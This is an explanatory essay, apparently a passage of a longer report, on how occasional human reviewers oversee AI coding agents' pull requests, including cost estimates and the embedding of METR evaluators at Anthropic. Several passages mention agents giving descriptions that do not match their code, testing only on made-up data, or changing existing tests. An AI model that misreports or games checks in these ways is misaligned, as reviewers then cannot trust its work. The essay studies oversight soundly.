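A reviewer can read a pull request with little more than a login, but to run the changed code she needs the same working environment as a newcomer, which can take weeks to set up. Running the code can reveal failures that automated runs miss. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a fintech startup, describes an engineer who found that a test in an agent's pull request failed in three of five runs on a local machine, although the project's automated run had passed. A test that fails 60% of the time still has a 40% chance of passing a single run, so a reviewer who looked only at the automated result might have suspected nothing. An occasional reviewer's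 account usually lasts until someone cancels it, but her installed environment may stop working as the project changes. A colleague or an agent could repair it before her next review.

Occasional reviewers also mostly don't need to relearn tools and technologies, since knowledge of them lasted well in Kang and Hahn's study. An AI assistant can explain a common database at review time, but perhaps not the payroll system's in-house report generator.

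The reviewer needs to remember the architecture to judge whether the agent put a change in the right component and to know where else to look. Developers remember architecture better than details, and a short overview can remind her of any parts she has forgotten. The main risk is that someone has replaced a whole component since her last visit. A list of components added or removed since then would show this and take a minute to read.

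The product domain is harder to classify. Knowledge of it also tends to last, so the reviewer should not have to relearn how pensions work every quarter, but she does need to hear about new rules. Tom in the finance department can tell her what has changed if she asks.

### What she has to refresh at each visit

Project conventions matter for some decisions, and an occasional reviewer's knowledge of them may fade or go out of date between visits. But they are the easiest part of the ramp-up to automate. If the payroll team automatically blocks merges in the three days before payday, she doesn't have to remember the rule.

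She also needs to know whom to ask. Ana may have left since the last visit, or someone else may now own the bank file. It is unknown how quickly this knowledge goes out of date, but it presumably depends on how often people change jobs. One reliable contact can make up for most of the outdated knowledge.

### What she has to learn for each change

Occasional reviewers probably spend the most effort relearning low-level design and runtime behaviour. They need this knowledge to find defects, and according to the forgetting curve, they would lose most of their familiarity with a file after three months.

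Even an occasional reviewer with a perfect memory would have to read unfamiliar code if, for example, she studied the pay calculator in March and the agent changed the time-clock component in June. An agent can help by tracing which functions call the changed one, and tests can catch some of what she misses.

The reasons behind design decisions often stay true. For example, if the tax office requires an unusual rounding rule this year, it will probably still require it next year. But a large project has far too many such reasons to learn in advance, so an occasional reviewer has to find the ones behind the code she is reviewing. Other people can supply those reasons only if they wrote them down or still remember them.

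### Reading the record of the agent's work

Unlike the newcomers in the studies above, an occasional reviewer also has to find out what someone asked the agent to do and what it did.

For example, when the agent sped up the payroll system's nightly job by recalculating fewer months of pay, the reviewer might see from the request that someone had asked only for a faster job, not for less back pay. The reviewer might also see from the agent's log that it tested the change only on made-up employees, none of whom had late corrections to their hours, and could then conclude very little from the passing tests.

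People can often fill such gaps from memory. A colleague who changed the job two months ago may remember why, but an agent's session may have ended long before the review, so the record may be all the reviewer has.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries with code review experience. Respondents wanted AI-written changes to have a limited scope, reasons that fitted the project, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, someone to respond to comments, and someone to maintain the code after it was merged. The researchers call the work reviewers must do when these are missing "reviewability debt". Respondents did not reject changes simply because an AI had written them. The survey recorded what people said they would do, and they may be less demanding when they are busy.

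Even insiders don't always know whether a person or an AI agent did the work. An engineer at the fintech startup rated the statement "I know whether they or an agent session prepared it" 2 out of 5. Disclosure rules could help. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories, and about half of those policies required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

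### The answers for each part

In the table below, "measured" means a study produced evidence that nearly answers the question, though never for occasional reviewers. "Inferred" means the answer follows from related evidence, and "unknown" means the studies above provide little evidence.

| Part of project knowledge | Does she need it to judge a change? | Does it last between visits? | Can someone else supply it on the day? | When she has to learn it |
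|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and working environment | A login always, a running system sometimes (inferred) | Accounts do, installed software less so (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Once, plus repairs |
| Tools and technologies | Partly (inferred) | Mostly (measured) | Yes, for common tools (inferred) | Once |
| Architecture | Yes, for orientation (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | Mostly, from an overview (inferred) | Once, plus major changes |
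| Low-level design and runtime behaviour | Yes (measured) | Poorly (measured) | Partly (inferred) | For each change |
| Design rationale and history | Often (measured) | Unknown | Only if someone recorded or remembers it (inferred) | For each change |
| Product domain | For some changes (inferred) | Mostly (measured) | Yes, if she knows to ask (inferred) | Once, plus new rules |
| Process and conventions | For some changes (inferred) | Poorly (measured) | Largely, from written rules and automatic checks (inferred) | At each visit |
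| People and who knows what | When she needs to refer a question (inferred) | Unknown | Yes, from one good contact (inferred) | At each visit |
| Record of the agent's work | Yes (inferred) | Each change has a new one | A summary at best (inferred) | For each change |

Some of the measured answers are weak. The evidence on low-level design includes people's ratings of their own familiarity, and three other answers depend on Kang and Hahn's artificial project data.

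### What a visit costs

In this example with invented numbers, the payroll reviewer first spends 40 hours learning the system. Her first review comes a week or a quarter later. Before each 1.5-hour review, she spends half an hour refreshing what she knew if a week has passed since her last visit, or 3 hours if a quarter has passed.

- Weekly reviews: 40 + 52 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 144 hours in the first year, or about 2.8 hours per review.
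- Quarterly reviews: 40 + 4 × (1.5 + 3) = 58 hours in the first year, or 14.5 hours per review.

The reviewer spends just over half of her time on reviews if she visits weekly. If she visits quarterly, she spends about a tenth of it on reviews and the rest on learning and relearning.

Quarterly reviews still take less time over the year, so this does not mean that she should visit more often. But at 1.5 hours each, they also cover far less of the agent's work. To examine as much as a weekly reviewer does, she would need 19.5 hours for each quarterly review, and the yearly total would be 130 hours, close to the 144 for weekly reviews. The stronger argument for weekly visits is that they limit the damage from mistakes. If the agent's changes go live before she sees them, an overtime error could affect three paydays before she finds it in a quarterly review.

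The next table varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Hours per weekly review | Hours per quarterly review |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2.8 | 14.5 |
| Initial learning takes 80 hours | 3.5 | 24.5 |
| Each review takes 3 hours | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| Refreshing takes twice as long | 3.3 | 17.5 |
| Second year, with no initial learning | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Refreshing time follows the forgetting curve | 6.3 | 41.5 |

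Initial learning time matters most for a quarterly reviewer in her first year, because she spreads it over only four reviews. Doubling it adds ten hours to each review. For a weekly reviewer, the length of the review itself matters most.

The 40-hour figure may be far too low. Abdel-Hamid's simulation assumes that a newcomer takes 80 working days, or about 640 hours, to become an experienced member of the team. If the reviewer needed that long, each quarterly review in the first year would take about 165 hours, including ramp-up, and paying a maintainer would make more sense. She probably needs much less time, since she does not have to write code and can ignore components that the agent never touches.

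After the first year, refreshing takes up two thirds of a quarterly reviewer's time, and the refresh time is also the number with the widest plausible range. On the forgetting curve, a reviewer loses about 10% of her familiarity in a week and 75% in a quarter. The last row of the table assumes that relearning takes the same share of the original 40 hours, or about 4 hours before each weekly review and 30 before each quarterly one.

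Thirty hours is probably too high, because people may relearn faster than they first learned, and the reviewer has to refresh her knowledge only of what the new changes affect. The original figure of 3 hours is right only if a tenth of that time is enough. Nobody has measured where the real figure lies between 3 and 30 hours, so a team that wants to plan such reviews would do best to time its own.

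### Reviews of agents' work in practice

The example also unrealistically treats every review as equally long. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests tended either to merge at once or to go through repeated failed attempts. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) linked review effort to how much code the change contained and how widely it was spread. A quarterly visit could therefore take twenty minutes or several days. If the reviewer has left by the time the agent submits a corrected version, she has to refresh her memory again.

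Studies disagree about whether agents' pull requests take longer to review. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reported that accepted pull requests took 17.2 hours for GitHub Copilot and 3.9 hours for people, while those from OpenAI's Codex were about ten times as fast as people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all the agents merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort* found a longer median time for agents than for people.

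Agents may have received different kinds of tasks in each sample, and the faster ones may have made smaller changes. These times are also a poor measure of how hard anyone worked. A time of 17 hours could mean that somebody studied the pull request throughout or that nobody opened it until the end, and a very quick merge may mean that nobody read the code.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% were reviewed only by AI agents, 31% by both agents and people, and 10% only by people.

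The 61% figure needs context because review rates differed between repositories. In repositories where the researchers could compare agents' pull requests with people's, 71% of the agents' received a review, compared with 65% of people's. In the remaining repositories, about 74% of agents' pull requests received no review. Perhaps many of these came from developers who watched the agent work and then merged the result without a formal review.

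The difference is clearer in who does the reviewing. In the repositories that allowed a comparison, people alone reviewed 8% of the agents' pull requests that received a review, compared with 25% of those written by people. About a quarter of people's comments on the agents' work were commands to an AI tool, such as an instruction to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's work. Someone can give that instruction without knowing why the check failed, so these comments are poor evidence that the reviewer understood the change. The remaining comments are not much better evidence, because Duma and colleagues counted both detailed criticism and a simple "thanks" as human review.

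### Does review slow down when firms adopt agents?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It analyses about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026 at 718 firms that used Jellyfish's software. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet. This method assumes that the firms would otherwise have developed in similar ways.

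After firms adopted AI agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the firms did not complete significantly more of the tasks in their issue trackers, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

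*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Commits rose by a cumulative 180% with autonomous agents, but releases rose by only 30%. According to the paper, this is consistent with human bottlenecks, which could include testing and planning as well as review.

Chen and Stratton's result does not show that reviewers slowed down because they were unfamiliar with the code. A maintainer who had worked on the payroll system for ten years would also need longer if agents submitted more changes and more of them had faults. The larger share of changes that needed revision suggests that the slowdown was partly due to lower-quality changes. To find the effect of unfamiliarity, researchers would have to compare reviewers who know a project with those who do not, before and after the same firm adopts agents.

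An occasional reviewer could well slow down more than the reviewers in these firms, many of whom presumably worked on the code themselves, but the study provides no estimate of how much more.

### Letting the agent explain the project

An occasional reviewer could try to save time by asking the agent, which can describe the architecture, trace what happens when the nightly job runs and summarise its own change within minutes.

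If this halved the time spent on both initial learning and refreshing in the example, a quarterly review would take 8 hours instead of 14.5, and a weekly one 2.1 instead of 2.8. Occasional reviewers would gain the most because they spend so much of their time learning.

She now relies on the agent whose work she is judging, so she may miss its mistakes. For example, the agent might wrongly infer from the test database that wards never correct their hours late, write code that recalculates one month of pay, and explain that one month is enough. The explanation matches the code because both come from the same mistake, which can happen even if the agent isn't trying to deceive her. The explanation also influences what she checks. If it presents the change as a simple speed-up, she may check only the speed.

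Some explanations do not match the code. Duma and colleagues cite research by Gong and colleagues, who found that agents' pull requests with inaccurate descriptions were less likely to be accepted and took longer to merge. This suggests that reviewers notice some mismatches, although the pull requests may have had other faults too. A careful outsider can find a mismatch by comparing the explanation with the code, but that comparison won't reveal a mistake that appears in both.

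A second agent offers some protection, particularly if it doesn't see the first agent's explanation. The fintech engineer used agents to review agents' work, then checked their findings, and described the effort as moving "away from reading code and more towards decisions". But *Who Approved This?* points out that someone who validates an agent's findings checks only what the agent found, and may overlook the same problems it missed.

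Tests that existed before the agent's change are better evidence than tests the agent wrote for it, which may contain the same misunderstanding. The payroll team's rule that a change to the tax code must first reproduce last year's payslips is especially useful, because it compares the system with payments that people have already checked and complained about. The reviewer should also check whether the agent changed any existing tests. Even then, METR's maintainers would have declined to merge about half of the AI patches that passed.

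The reviewer can use the project's history to check the agent's explanations independently. If the agent says that the tax office requires the odd rounding, she can ask where it found this and read the original entry in the issue tracker. This takes a few minutes and little project knowledge. The check will probably become less useful as agents write more of the commit messages and issue reports, because the history will increasingly consist of agents' own explanations.

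A maintainer can notice things that are missing from both the tests and the history. The reviewer's question to them should be specific, such as "Do wards ever correct their hours after more than a month?" Like mentoring, this takes up an experienced colleague's time. Half an hour at each visit would add up to 2 hours a year for quarterly reviews and 26 for weekly ones. Asking also requires a maintainer who still knows the code, and there may not be one if an agent has written most of the project and nobody else has followed the work.

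These checks use up some of the time that the explanations save. If they add an hour per visit, a quarterly review takes 9 hours, still far less than the original 14.5. A weekly review takes 3.1 hours, slightly more than it did without the agent's help. A weekly reviewer saves time only if she can keep the checks under about 40 minutes, which may be realistic, since she has forgotten less and has fewer changes to check.

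### Placing outside reviewers inside an organisation

Another way to reduce the problems caused by unfamiliarity is to place outside reviewers inside the organisation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this with a team from METR in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company understands.

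EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace, and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee.

The METR staff assess the risks of a company's AI systems, a much broader job than deciding whether to merge a pull request. But they face a similar difficulty, because the company knows far more than they do. Employee-like access gives them the working environment, and sitting among the staff makes it easier to find out who to ask. This access does not replace expertise, and EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators also need skills suited to the systems they assess.

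The evidence for METR's earlier review of Anthropic, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, included a less redacted version of the company's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers who work this way have to know what to ask, and the company writes the answers, so these reviewers have some of the same problems as someone who relies on an agent's explanations.

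A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 on a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The work began before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. The team studied internal performance data, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, so it could compare what people said with the records. Anyone who worked on this full time spent eleven times the 40 hours of initial learning in the payroll example, though much of that time must have gone on the assessment itself.

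METR worked inside the company but was not fully independent of it, and its access to internal systems and unreleased models had limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within certain categories and decides what falls into them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted information. Readers cannot check the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

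Other companies may not go as far. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.
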